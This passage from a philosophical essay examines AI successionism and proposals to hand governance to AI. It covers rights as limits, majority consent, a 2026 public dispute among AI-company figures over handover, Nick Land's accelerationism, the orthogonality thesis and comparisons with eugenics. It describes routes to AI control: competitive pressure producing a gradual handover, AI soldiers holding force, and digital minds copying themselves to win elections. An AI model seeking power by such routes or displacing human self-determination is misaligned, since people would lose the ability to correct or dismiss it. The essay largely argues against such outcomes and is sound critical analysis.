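
### Rights as limits

A successionist who accepts all this can still ask why rights should block a much better world. In the earlier invented example, the AI minds had 15 times as much welfare as humanity, and that looks like a lot to give up to uphold a treaty.

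Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known answers. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning limits on what you may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless the police punish an innocent man for a crime. Nozick thought the police may not frame him, even though one violation of rights would prevent five. He argued that there are only separate people, each with one life, and no larger being called society that gains from the man's loss. The man gets nothing in return for being used to benefit others.

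Dworkin, a legal philosopher, described rights as trumps in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). In his view, a government may base most of its decisions on the general interest. For example, a city can knock down a few shops to build a railway if enough people will use the railway and the city compensates the shops' owners. But if a person has a right to something, the government can't take it away just because most people would be better off.

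Neither Nozick nor Dworkin held that rights can never give way. Nozick left open whether a side constraint might yield to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and Dworkin accepted exceptions in emergencies. A successionist could claim that an empty galaxy is such a catastrophe, because it might have held trillions of happy minds. But no one is suffering in an empty galaxy, so it would be strange to call it an emergency, and even stranger to kill 8 billion people to end it.

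### Can a majority consent for everyone?

If 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people voted to let AI replace humanity, about 83 million would have voted against it, roughly the population of Germany. The 99% could give up their own lives or their own chance of having children, but not anyone else's, because rights are meant to protect people even when they are outvoted.

Dworkin also distinguished *personal* preferences, about what you will have yourself, from *external* preferences, about what other people should have. He thought that counting external preferences would let some people count twice, once for their own lives and again for someone else's. A successionist who wants to become software has a personal preference, but if he wants other people gone because the future will be more beautiful without them, that preference is external. By Dworkin's argument, a fair vote on whether those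 people may live would leave it out.

Supporters sometimes suggest that people would agree if they understood what was on offer. Torres finds this very doubtful, because most people don't want the promised future of uploaded minds and galactic expansion. Even if people would agree, that wouldn't be enough. Dworkin wrote of hypothetical contracts in general that such a contract "is no contract at all". For example, your neighbour can't sell your car without asking you just because you would have accepted the price.

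A majority has more authority over government. Countries change their constitutions by majorities, often large ones, and people who voted against the change still have to live under it. So voters could presumably choose to give an AI considerable power. They would have more trouble making the choice permanent, because children and people not yet born couldn't have voted on it. The French constitution of 1793 declared that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. One country also couldn't decide for the others. Both covenants open with the right of all peoples to self-determination, so a vote in the United States to let an AI run the world would give Kenyans no reason to obey the AI.

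### The dispute over handover in late 2026

All of this was abstract until people in the AI industry began arguing in public about who should govern. The fullest case for AI rule came from Bentham's Bulldog, in the guest post that Forethought published in June 2026. His main argument is that almost every past society mistreated some group on an enormous scale while thinking itself decent, and he doubts that ours is an exception. He worries that people ignore the suffering of wild animals and will one day ignore that of digital minds. He hopes that virtuous AIs that kept reflecting on morality would notice and correct such moral mistakes.

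He guesses that a future nobody steers by any moral view would have less than 10% of the value of one built on a compromise among reasonable views, and that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future. On those figures, leaving humans in charge would achieve less than 1% (0.1 × 0.1) of what was possible. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and they support handing control to AIs only if the AIs would find better values than ours and act on them.

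He argues against having AIs advise while humans decide, because people would ignore the advice when it mattered most. We correct the errors we don't mind correcting, so the remaining ones would be those we are most attached to. Decisions may also have to be made faster than any person can make them. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

In chess, though, everybody agrees about what counts as winning. Carlsen can tell you which move to make, but his skill doesn't qualify him to decide whether you should spend your Sunday playing chess. People in politics disagree about what they are trying to achieve, as well as how to achieve it.

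Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (2026) makes a different case, based on what is good for humans. He calls successionism very bad and objects to critics who group it with handover. He sees the state as a service provider, like rubbish collectors, and thinks we should let machines provide the service if they would do it better.

Alexander sets out five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest, and the weakest is hard to dismiss. Today, a president who wants to be a tyrant needs soldiers to obey him and workers to keep the economy going, and both may refuse. Once machines do both jobs, he no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Alexander would therefore make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself instead of to any person. This gives AIs the final say over the use of force, but the aim is to protect people's right to take part in government.

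In his next version, voters amend the constitution so that an AI can run for president. The covenant lets citizens govern through "freely chosen representatives" and requires "genuine periodic elections", and an AI president that had to stand again in four years could satisfy both. In another version, each citizen trains an AI to negotiate and vote for her, and can overrule it at any time. Alexander prefers the strongest version to the others if the AI is fully aligned. In that version, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, which would end their right to periodic elections.

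Teslo, a writer, published her objection on 11 November. She distinguishes supporters of handover from people who welcome extinction, but argues that even if the plan went well, it would leave people as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She asks what democracy would mean there, and when most of humanity would have consented to the plan. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and how people whose work nobody needed would stay useful to one another.

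A referendum might address her point about consent, as long as voters could hold another one later, but not her point about self-determination if the AI made all the decisions from then on.

Two weeks later, on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, had reached a consensus. They thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The argument she attributes to this side starts with self-driving cars: once they are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI became better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be foolish, and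 perhaps wrong, for people to insist on keeping control.

The evidence about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more mixed. Mills quotes him saying that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AIs could lead research groups and give orders to humans, and he described one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. But Mills also reports him saying that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that he has often defended human control. A slide disclosed in litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but it is several years old and so is weak evidence of what Amodei believes now.

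Amodei replied on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes. He denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" and called turning over governance to AI a terrible idea. He said defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said nobody should trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security even if it were true. He said the argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

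Anthropic's CEO distinguished governing from doing particular tasks. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he thinks having AI drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases, but he may want limits where AI eliminates too many jobs or builds its own successors.

That distinction is sound, and both headlines of the original Axios article blurred it. A hospital that lets software set radiation doses hands over a decision without giving up anyone's free will. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his previous remarks. Most of those remarks fit the distinction reasonably well, since driving and research are tasks. Allocating an economy's resources is much closer to governing, though he raised this only as a possibility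 and said that the AIs' choices could derive from human values.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and finds other leaders at Anthropic much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover. This is one person's estimate, published three weeks after she moved to San Francisco.

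*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* accepts that Amodei wants democratic oversight of AI but objects that it starts too late. His company, Anthropic, once worked with a nonprofit to consult about 1,000 Americans on Claude's principles, and he told CBS that elected governments might jointly oversee the technology. The article argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking people whether they wanted anyone to build it. This objection is fair and applies equally to Amodei's rivals.

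Those rivals had been publicly supporting human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* includes the principle that human institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs". Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans without changing their products. Everyone involved had a commercial interest, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market the week before.

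In public, then, the executives agree that AI should not govern. Even if they all mean it, they could still bring about a handover. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball called the expectation that machines will displace humans as the driving force of society a "silent consensus". He said that people in the industry share it because they think it's inevitable, not because they think it's good, and he urged his audience to reject it. If each company or ministry that lets AI decide outcompetes those that don't, control could pass to AIs without a vote or a coup. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports a similar point from Altman, that preventing a gradual handover means dealing with competitive pressure.

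### Could better decisions replace the right to take part?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democracy is valuable only for its results. He points out that we don't let children vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should choose which treatments to develop. If so, a government that reliably produced better results could replace elections without anyone losing anything important.

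His examples are weaker than they look. Children get the vote when they grow up, but under a permanent handover nobody would ever get it. Experts choose which drugs to test, but elected governments set the research budget, and patients can refuse the drugs.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to rule. His imagined reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The UN General Assembly took a similar position in 1960, when it declared that a lack of political or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying a colony's independence. Colonial governments had often claimed to rule better than the local people would. They were usually serving themselves, but the declaration makes no exception for governments whose claim was true.

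Still, Amodei's argument doesn't fully apply to AI. Autocracy is wrong partly because it places one person above everybody else, and under an AI ruler all humans could at least be equal to each other. A single voter among 100 million also has almost no control over the result, so she would lose far less by losing her vote than by losing the right to choose her husband. It matters more that voters together would lose the power to dismiss a government. They need that power even if the AI decides better than they would, because they might be wrong about the AI, or it might change.

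John Stuart Mill raised another problem in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He asked what sort of people would grow up under an all-wise despot. Mill thought they would stop thinking about public affairs, because their thoughts would make no difference, and would gradually lose the ability to do so. Under AI rule, that loss would make it harder for people to reverse the handover, even if they were free to. After a century of excellent AI government, few humans might know how to run a health service, and most would vote to keep the AI in charge.

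If AIs turn out to be persons, they may also have a right to take part in government, and Bentham's Bulldog is right that keeping billions of them voteless would be a serious wrong. But equal suffrage relies on voters being unable to copy themselves. A party of digital minds could win any election by running enough extra copies the night before. To let humans share power without losing all of it, a constitution could cap the number of new voters or give humans and AIs separate chambers, each with a veto over changes to the other's rights.

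Any such arrangement would need someone to enforce it. A law that lets voters dismiss an AI government protects them only if soldiers would enforce the dismissal, and in Alexander's first proposal the soldiers are also AIs.

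## Are these views a form of moral nihilism?

Vetoes and elections would protect people from powerful AIs only as long as someone powerful thought people were worth protecting. Critics who call successionists nihilists suspect that some of the people building AI no longer think this. These critics may mean that successionists believe that nothing is right or wrong, that human life has no meaning, or that human interests don't matter. Someone could hold one of these beliefs without holding the others.

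### What the charge could mean

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the standard statement of moral nihilism in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Philosophers call his view error theory. Mackie thought that when people call torture wrong, they mean that it is wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. He argued that nothing is wrong in that sense, so everyone who calls torture wrong is mistaken, much as everyone who accused a neighbour of witchcraft was.

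He had two main arguments. Moral codes vary between societies, and he thought people's ways of life explained this better than differences in moral insight did. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. He also thought objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe. A moral fact would somehow have a demand built into it, unlike a fact about a rock's weight, and we would need a special sense to detect it.

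Error theory, the view that moral claims are false, can't support the claim that AI ought to replace us, because that is a moral claim too. If Mackie was right, nothing morally forbids AI from taking our place, but nothing forbids us from destroying every data centre either. Mackie still wanted people to keep morality. He thought they had to invent it in order to live together, and in 1978 he defended a moral theory based on individual rights.

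The best-known successionists make moral claims. Richard Sutton thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves, Derek Shiller calls replacing ourselves good and decent, and Daniel Faggella wants a successor with great moral value. These claims may be mistaken, but none of the three is arguing for moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong.

The second accusation, that successionists think life is meaningless, also fits most of them poorly. The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* compares two groups who welcome a world without us. Anti-humanists, who are appalled by what people have done to nature, think the universe can have meaning with no conscious beings in it. Transhumanists think it needs minds to have meaning, but that those minds needn't be human. The futurist Ray Kurzweil calls turning "dumb" matter into intelligence "the ultimate destiny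 of the universe", which implies that he thinks the universe has a purpose.

The Atlantic suggests that these views appeal to people who trust science and yet long for "an absolute moral imperative". On this account, giving up our existence for the good of the planet or the cosmos would give our lives meaning. This is a guess about motives, but if it's right, such people are the opposite of nihilists.

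The third accusation, that human interests count for nothing, isn't really nihilism, since someone could believe it and also believe that the interests of AIs count for a lot. Few people who welcome human extinction believe it. David Benatar asks what is "so special" about a world with moral agents in it, but he opposes having children because he thinks human suffering matters so much. Shiller argues that humanity could die out in reasonable comfort, a premise he wouldn't need if he thought our comfort didn't count.

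### Nick Land

Nick Land is a harder case. He was born in Britain in 1962, taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, and in 1995 co-founded a group there that mixed philosophy with science fiction, the occult and rave culture. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the neo-reactionary right, which rejects democracy. Vincent Lê's Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) argues that Land has aimed throughout to attack human narcissism, our habit of thinking that reality revolves around us. Around 1988 Land hoped that a revolt against capitalism would break the habit. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because its technology was leading to a superintelligence that would show how limited our minds are.

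Land describes capitalism as a process of positive feedback, which amplifies change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Negative feedback limits change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because a room is too warm. Land thinks commerce and industry drive each other's growth. Factories give merchants more to sell, the profits pay for better factories, and the process speeds up and runs more and more by itself.

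In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land writes that this process is "inherently nihilistic" because it has no purpose beyond itself, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". By itself, this is a claim about capitalism, not morality. Someone can say that a forest fire has no purpose beyond spreading and still want to save the village in its path. But Land adds that the point of analysing capitalism, or nihilism, "is to do more of it". He also thinks events are speeding up so much that people are losing the time to deliberate, and that any public debate about whether to slow down is probably starting too late.

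Land goes further in a blog post called "Against Orthogonality", which Malcolm Pollack discusses in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that an advanced AI with almost any goal would also try to preserve itself, gain resources, use them efficiently and be creative, because these help it achieve its goal. Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". In his view, nature produces new ends only when a means outgrows its original use. Parents' love for their children, which evolved because it helped genes spread, would be an example. If Land is right, human purposes have no authority that an AI would need to respect. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* reports that he also loathed the language of human rights and tried to debunk the idea behind it, that we are all part of humanity.

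Lê contrasts Land's view with effective accelerationism, using the investor Marc Andreessen as his example. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that it works for us, while Land thinks it works for nobody. This contrast fits Andreessen better than the movement's founders, who, like Land, have no special allegiance to biology. But the founders use their thermodynamic argument to claim that the process serves a purpose we should adopt, whereas Land thinks its only purpose is to produce more of itself.

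Many readers have called Land a nihilist. Lê's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019) describes his philosophy as nihilistic and antihumanist, and e-flux, an art and theory journal, calls his vision of capitalism "rabidly nihilistic". Land seems to think that human interests have no special claim on the future, and he comes closer than any other prominent successionist to thinking they count for nothing. But he probably thinks some things are good, because he treats intelligence as a standard of value. On his blog, he wrote that even the most confused struggle towards greater intelligence is good in its own way. In the Aeon essay, as quoted by Science and Culture Today, Lê writes that Land finds the no-human future joyous, and that his one commitment is to "an absolute — if inhuman — knowing of the real".

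If he means that intelligence really is worth more than we are, he isn't a moral nihilist and has to explain why it is. If he only means that he likes the idea, he has stated a preference, which gives nobody else a reason to accept being replaced.

Land's best attempt at an explanation is a post called "Will-to-Think". He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't predict. Land asks whether we trust anything more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks saying yes would be self-defeating, because we would have to use our intelligence to decide what else to trust.

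But using your intelligence to make a decision doesn't commit you to valuing intelligence above everything else. Suppose a mother is offered a drug that would double her intelligence but might leave her indifferent to her children. She could think hard about it and still refuse. She could also look for safer ways to become wiser, such as studying, which would let her notice if she was starting to change for the worse. Land predicts that people who refuse will lose out to people who accept, but that wouldn't show that intelligence matters more than everything else.

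Land's attack on narcissism has a similar gap. Lê explains that it confronts us with the fact that we all die and that none of our values and ideals will truly survive. The philosopher Thomas Nagel answered this kind of thought in 1971. He argued that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same token nothing about that time matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. A nurse who eases a patient's pain does something worthwhile for the patient, even if nothing we value lasts forever.

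Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher whose first book shows Land's influence, has since turned against him. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he charges that Land's position "immunizes itself against reasons". Land's introduction to accelerationism gives this charge some support, since it ends by predicting that people will want to do something about acceleration and that colder accelerationists will laugh at them. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* objects that the prophecy of extinction assumes history has a fixed goal that will justify it in the end. Land would deny that anything needs justifying, but then it is hard to see why human extinction should be a good outcome.

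### Does nihilism follow from materialism?

Some critics think Land has simply followed modern science to its conclusion. Science and Culture Today, a site run by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, suggests that his philosophy may be "an inevitable outcome of eliminative materialism". Materialism is the view that everything is physical, and eliminative materialism adds that beliefs and desires, as we ordinarily understand them, don't exist. The site's summary of the reasoning in Lê's essay is roughly that living things are elaborate machines and death ends everything, so the machines that extinguish us will be better than we are.

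The conclusion doesn't follow. A bicycle and a bomb are both machines, but we can't infer from that which is better. A moral nihilist also can't consistently call anything "better". If materialism implied that nothing is good or bad, it would also imply that the new machines were no improvement on us.

Pollack makes a more careful version of the argument. He finds it plausible that on a purely naturalist view, love, justice and honour are adaptations that helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that our belief that they are anything more is an illusion. He thinks that if nature is all there is, no higher purpose exists and we are free to choose our own goals. The only alternative he can see is God. He also points out that Land can't *know* that there are no purposes outside nature, so Land is relying on faith too.

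Even if evolution explains our moral beliefs, it doesn't follow that morality is an illusion. Evolution presumably gave us our ability to count as well, because it helped our ancestors keep track of food and enemies, but that doesn't make arithmetic an illusion. A moral realist can say the same about our ability to see that cruelty is wrong. This reply is harder to defend for morality than for arithmetic, though, because miscounting predators was likely to get an ancestor killed, and it's less clear how being wrong about moral truth would have hurt anyone's chances of surviving or reproducing. So the origin of our moral beliefs gives us some reason to doubt moral realism, but it doesn't refute it.

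Most philosophers don't accept that the only choice is between God and nihilism. In a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. When asked for a more specific theory, nearly a third chose a version on which moral facts are part of the natural world, and only about 5% chose error theory. Philosophers can be mistaken as a group, but many evidently think they can accept science and still believe some things are morally wrong.

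In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis raised a darker fear about materialism, that people who stopped believing in an objective moral order would end up remaking humanity to suit their own impulses because they would have no other guide. In an essay from his 2024 series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith replies that people who think values come from human hearts, and not from the structure of the universe, can still care about other people's freedom and refuse to tyrannise anyone. Carlsmith is right that materialism doesn't force anyone to become a tyrant, though Lewis could answer that it gives someone who wants to be one no reason to stop.

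### Four combinations

Pollack shows that this dispute need not decide whether someone sides with humanity. Even if there is no higher purpose, he writes, he can choose to love his neighbour or to help human societies flourish, so either way he is "with the monkeys". The table generalizes his point, with an example of each combination.

| | Welcomes succession | Opposes succession |
|---|---|---|
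| Accepts moral realism | Daniel Faggella, who wants a successor to look for value that humans have not discovered | The Catholic Church, which teaches that every person has a God-given dignity |
| Denies moral realism | Nick Land, who thinks the drives of intelligence are the only real purposes | Bernard Williams, who thought that nothing matters to the universe and that humans matter to us |

The placements of Faggella and Land are uncertain. Faggella's search for value makes most sense if the value already exists, but he might mean that the successor would create it. Land might belong in the top row if he thinks intelligence is good regardless of what anyone wants. The bottom-left combination would make sense even without him, because someone who thinks all values are matters of taste could still prefer machines to people.

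You therefore can't infer whether someone would welcome succession from whether they believe in objective value. The two could still be correlated. Engineers who deny moral realism may be more or less relaxed about human extinction than other engineers, but nobody seems to have asked enough of them to find out.

A successionist who says that AI would reach higher goods than we can needs some standard for calling them higher. In fact, moral realism can make replacement harder to rule out. One reader of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* pointed out that once you say what determines value, you allow for the possibility that replacing humans is "objectively optimal". If value is pleasure, for example, AIs might have more of it. This argument doesn't work against someone who thinks that value depends on what people care about.

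Denying objective value also doesn't stop anyone from defending humanity. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that answering Land requires "a new moral reference frame" that keeps human agency. Such a frame would be useful, but people can object to being replaced without one. In a thought experiment by Carlsmith, a fairy offers you a modest prize if moral realism is true, but if it is false, she will burn you and your family alive. If nothing would matter without objective values, you should take the deal, because you could only gain by it. Nearly everyone would refuse, including people who are fairly confident that moral realism is true, because they care about their families whether or not objective values exist.

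### Would a more intelligent mind find the moral truth?

Some moral realists think we have less to fear from superintelligence than other people suppose. Their argument goes like this:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Minds can discover those truths by reasoning, and more intelligent minds reason better.
3. A mind that fully understands what is right will want to do it.
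4. So a superintelligence would tend to do what is right, even if its makers gave it some other goal.

Bentham's Bulldog defended an argument of this kind in 2023. He doesn't think it shows that every AI is safe, so he wants evidence that an AI has good motives before any handover.

The main reply is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant mind could devote itself to curing cancer or to making paperclips. The underlying view is that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. David Hume put this more starkly in 1739, when he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

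Bostrom pointed out that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral realism is also true, because a mind might know the moral truth and not care about it. Many people, for example, believe they should give more to charity but don't. Intelligence and education also don't reliably lead people to the moral truth. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

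A realist can answer that someone who isn't moved by the badness of agony hasn't fully understood it. This is plausible for creatures that have been in agony. But a machine that had never felt anything might understand every fact about pain except the one that would make it care. It isn't obvious that more processing power would help it understand that fact.

Land also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but he thinks a superintelligence would drop whatever goals people gave it and pursue its own growth. Omohundro's argument doesn't support this. It explains why an AI would want resources as a *means* to its other goals, and an AI that dropped those goals would lose that reason for wanting resources. Similarly, most people who save for retirement don't come to see saving as the whole purpose of life.

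The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a highly intelligent agent can lack good values, not an estimate of how often that will happen. So the realist's hope is reasonable, but we would want a guarantee before putting AIs permanently in charge. Even a superintelligence that did find the moral truth might find that it ought to leave us alone.

Carlsmith's series explores how much we should trust other minds when we have no such guarantee. He finds an attitude he calls "deep atheism" in the work of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A deep atheist thinks there is no God, and also doubts that we can trust nature, which produced cancer and famine as readily as sunsets, or that intelligence is inherently good. Sutton and Land are much more trusting. Both expect more intelligent beings to take over and think we should be glad of it.

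Carlsmith takes deep atheism seriously, and he opens the series with the story of Timothy Treadwell as a warning about misplaced trust. Treadwell spent thirteen summers living among wild bears in Alaska and believed he had befriended them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. But Carlsmith also admires Treadwell's gentleness, and wants people to meet AIs with some of that gentleness while remembering that AIs may be dangerous.

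Carlsmith also asks why, if even small differences in values could make a superintelligent AI's future worthless, a future controlled by *another human* would be any better. Few of us have thought our values through completely, and if we did, we might end up far apart. A person who trusted nobody else's values would want to control everything himself, which is what people fear a misaligned AI would do. Carlsmith suggests instead extending to AIs some of the tolerance and respect for boundaries that let people with very different values live side by side. We wouldn't have to give AIs control of the world, and the same norms would forbid them from seizing it.

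## Do people who hold these views care less about other people?

Even if most successionists aren't nihilists, critics can still accuse them of being callous, because a person can believe firmly in right and wrong and care very little about the people around him. Nobody seems to have measured how successionists treat other people. The available evidence is a few remarks, a disputed history, and a fair number of psychological studies of other groups.

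### What they have said about living people

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel asked Richard Sutton about race. The question was fair because Sutton predicts that the most intelligent beings will gain power and thinks we should welcome it, and racists have long claimed that some races are more intelligent than others. Sutton appealed to coexistence but also said that less intelligent people should accept losing out.

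How bad that remark is depends on what they would lose. A hospital with one job for a surgeon should hire the better applicant, and the other should accept that. A man with Down's syndrome may have to accept that he will never be a surgeon. But he shouldn't have to accept losing his home, his vote or his medical care because someone cleverer could make better use of them. Sutton's prediction is about resources and power in general, not particular jobs, so it's hard to be sure he meant only losses like being turned down for a job.

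His appeal to coexistence matches what he has said elsewhere. In an earlier interview, IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he argued that children learn compassion and fairness from adults who show them, and that an AI raised with trust and cooperation would learn to live alongside us. He also put money from his $500,000 share of the Turing Award into an institute where young researchers can work without commercial pressure. He doesn't sound as if he despises people. But this kind of coexistence protects the weak only if the strong are kind, and he advises people who lose out to accept it.

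He was blunter in the Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot excerpts. After his remark about human DNA, he added that our extinction would be OK if we were "holding the universe back" from being as good as it could be. That is a big "if", and he didn't claim that we are. But he answered a question about killing everyone alive by talking about the quality of the universe. He also compared AIs to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Few parents would, but the comparison leaves out the neighbours, who would want somebody to stop a grown-up child who was attacking them.

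The same essay quotes Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, who says he has often heard AI researchers argue at dinners and parties that people with children become too committed to the human species. In his telling, they think a "mind virus" makes parents favour people over AI, so nobody can trust parents on the subject. Lanier thinks that few people believe this but that they hold very influential positions. His account is second-hand and unsympathetic. Even if it is accurate, dismissing parents' judgment isn't the same as dismissing their welfare. A doctor may ignore a patient's opinion about antibiotics and still care about her health. But it is easier to ignore people's interests if you have already decided not to listen to what they say about them.

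Some of the remarks critics quote look different in context. Torres opens an article with Sam Altman's comment that if he weren't involved in AI himself, he would be asking "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Altman said this to The New Yorker in 2016, to explain why OpenAI was planning to let people around the world elect representatives to a new governing board. So he understood the objection and thought it deserved an answer, but OpenAI never set up the board. Torres also quotes Elon Musk saying "Fuck Earth". Musk said it with a laugh in an interview with Aeon, while arguing that people should settle other planets so that humanity would survive.

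Altman wants humans to merge with AI, and Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* accuses him of planning a paradise that would shut most people out. It claims that, according to Altman, AIs and digital people will enslave everyone who doesn't merge. In 2016 he said that without a merger, either we would enslave the AI or it would enslave us. He was warning about what would happen if nobody merged, not describing a plan for people who refuse. The article also predicts that billionaires would keep poor people out of the digital world. That could happen, since effective HIV drugs reached rich countries in the 1990s and most Africans who needed them waited many years longer. But Altman doesn't say he wants that, and the article itself quotes him hoping that the "insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us".

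Truthdig makes a better point about harm that people are already suffering. It reports that OpenAI faces eight wrongful death lawsuits from families who say ChatGPT encouraged suicides or murders, and it objects to the idea that a wonderful future makes such harms worthwhile. Anyone who expects trillions of happy digital people can be tempted to reason this way, because almost any present harm looks small next to that number. But companies can also neglect their customers without holding any such belief about the future, as tobacco executives did when they hid the dangers of smoking.

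### The comparison with eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and Émile Torres argue that the trouble goes back much further than the AI industry. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to the eugenics movement. (TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.)

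Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for trying to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Governments later used force to do this. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom doctors had labelled "feeble-minded", and Nazi Germany sterilised hundreds of thousands before it began to murder disabled people.

Gebru and Torres then trace the idea into transhumanism and AI research. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Nick Bostrom, who did much to make human extinction an academic subject, wrote in 2002 that humanity might decline if its less intelligent members kept having more children, although he thought genetic engineering would probably arrive first. In a 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list, he had claimed that black people are less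 intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Microsoft researchers who reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 in 2023 took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement that also made claims about race and IQ. Gebru and Torres conclude that the old habit of ranking people has survived. They think the race for AGI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, and that talk of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid responsibility.

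A shared intellectual history like this can suggest where to look for prejudice, but it doesn't prove that the prejudice exists. Huxley also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and few people think his views discredit wildlife conservation. Bostrom apologised for the email in 2023 and said he completely repudiated it, though some critics complained that he had avoided saying whether he believed in genetic differences in intelligence between races. In any case, he is a poor example of a successionist, since he has spent much of his career warning that AI might destroy us. The seven movements also contain people who disagree about nearly everything. Effective altruists, for instance, have paid for enormous numbers of mosquito nets in some of the poorest parts of Africa, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they rank Africans lowest.

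Modern transhumanists say they want to widen people's choices, whereas eugenicists took choices away. That is a large difference. Critics of genetic enhancement answer that free choices can still harm others when many people make them. If most rich parents select their embryos for intelligence, nobody has forced them to, but a child of ordinary intelligence may grow up among people who regard him as a mistake.

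The resemblance between successionist and eugenic arguments matters more than the historical link between them. Eugenicists ranked people by a trait, usually intelligence, and concluded that those at the bottom should have fewer descendants or none. Some successionists rank humans below AI by the same trait and conclude that humans should give way to it. This conclusion applies to all humans, so it doesn't favour any race, and a successionist can point out that he has put himself in the inferior group. But if greater intelligence entitles a being to more of the world, it is hard to explain why the rule should apply only between humans and machines. Sutton applied it among humans too in his remark about less intelligent people.

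Other successionists don't need that rule. Derek Shiller's case for replacing humanity with artificial creatures depends on how good their lives would be, and he rules out force. So the comparison with eugenics fits successionists who argue from intelligence much better than those who argue from welfare.

### Does belief in human superiority make people more prejudiced?

Will Kymlicka bases his claim that human supremacism makes people crueller to other humans on research by Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson. If they are right, people who deny that humans are special should, if anything, be nicer to other people.

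In *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization*, Costello (2012) theorizes that believing humans are superior to animals makes it easier to dehumanize people. People have often justified cruelty by comparing their victims to animals, as when slaveholders called Africans apes and Nazis called Jews rats. The comparison works as an insult only if animals are considered inferior. On this theory, a child who learns that humans rank far above animals also learns that he can degrade people he dislikes by ranking them with animals. If humans and animals seem closer together, calling someone an animal does less to exclude him.

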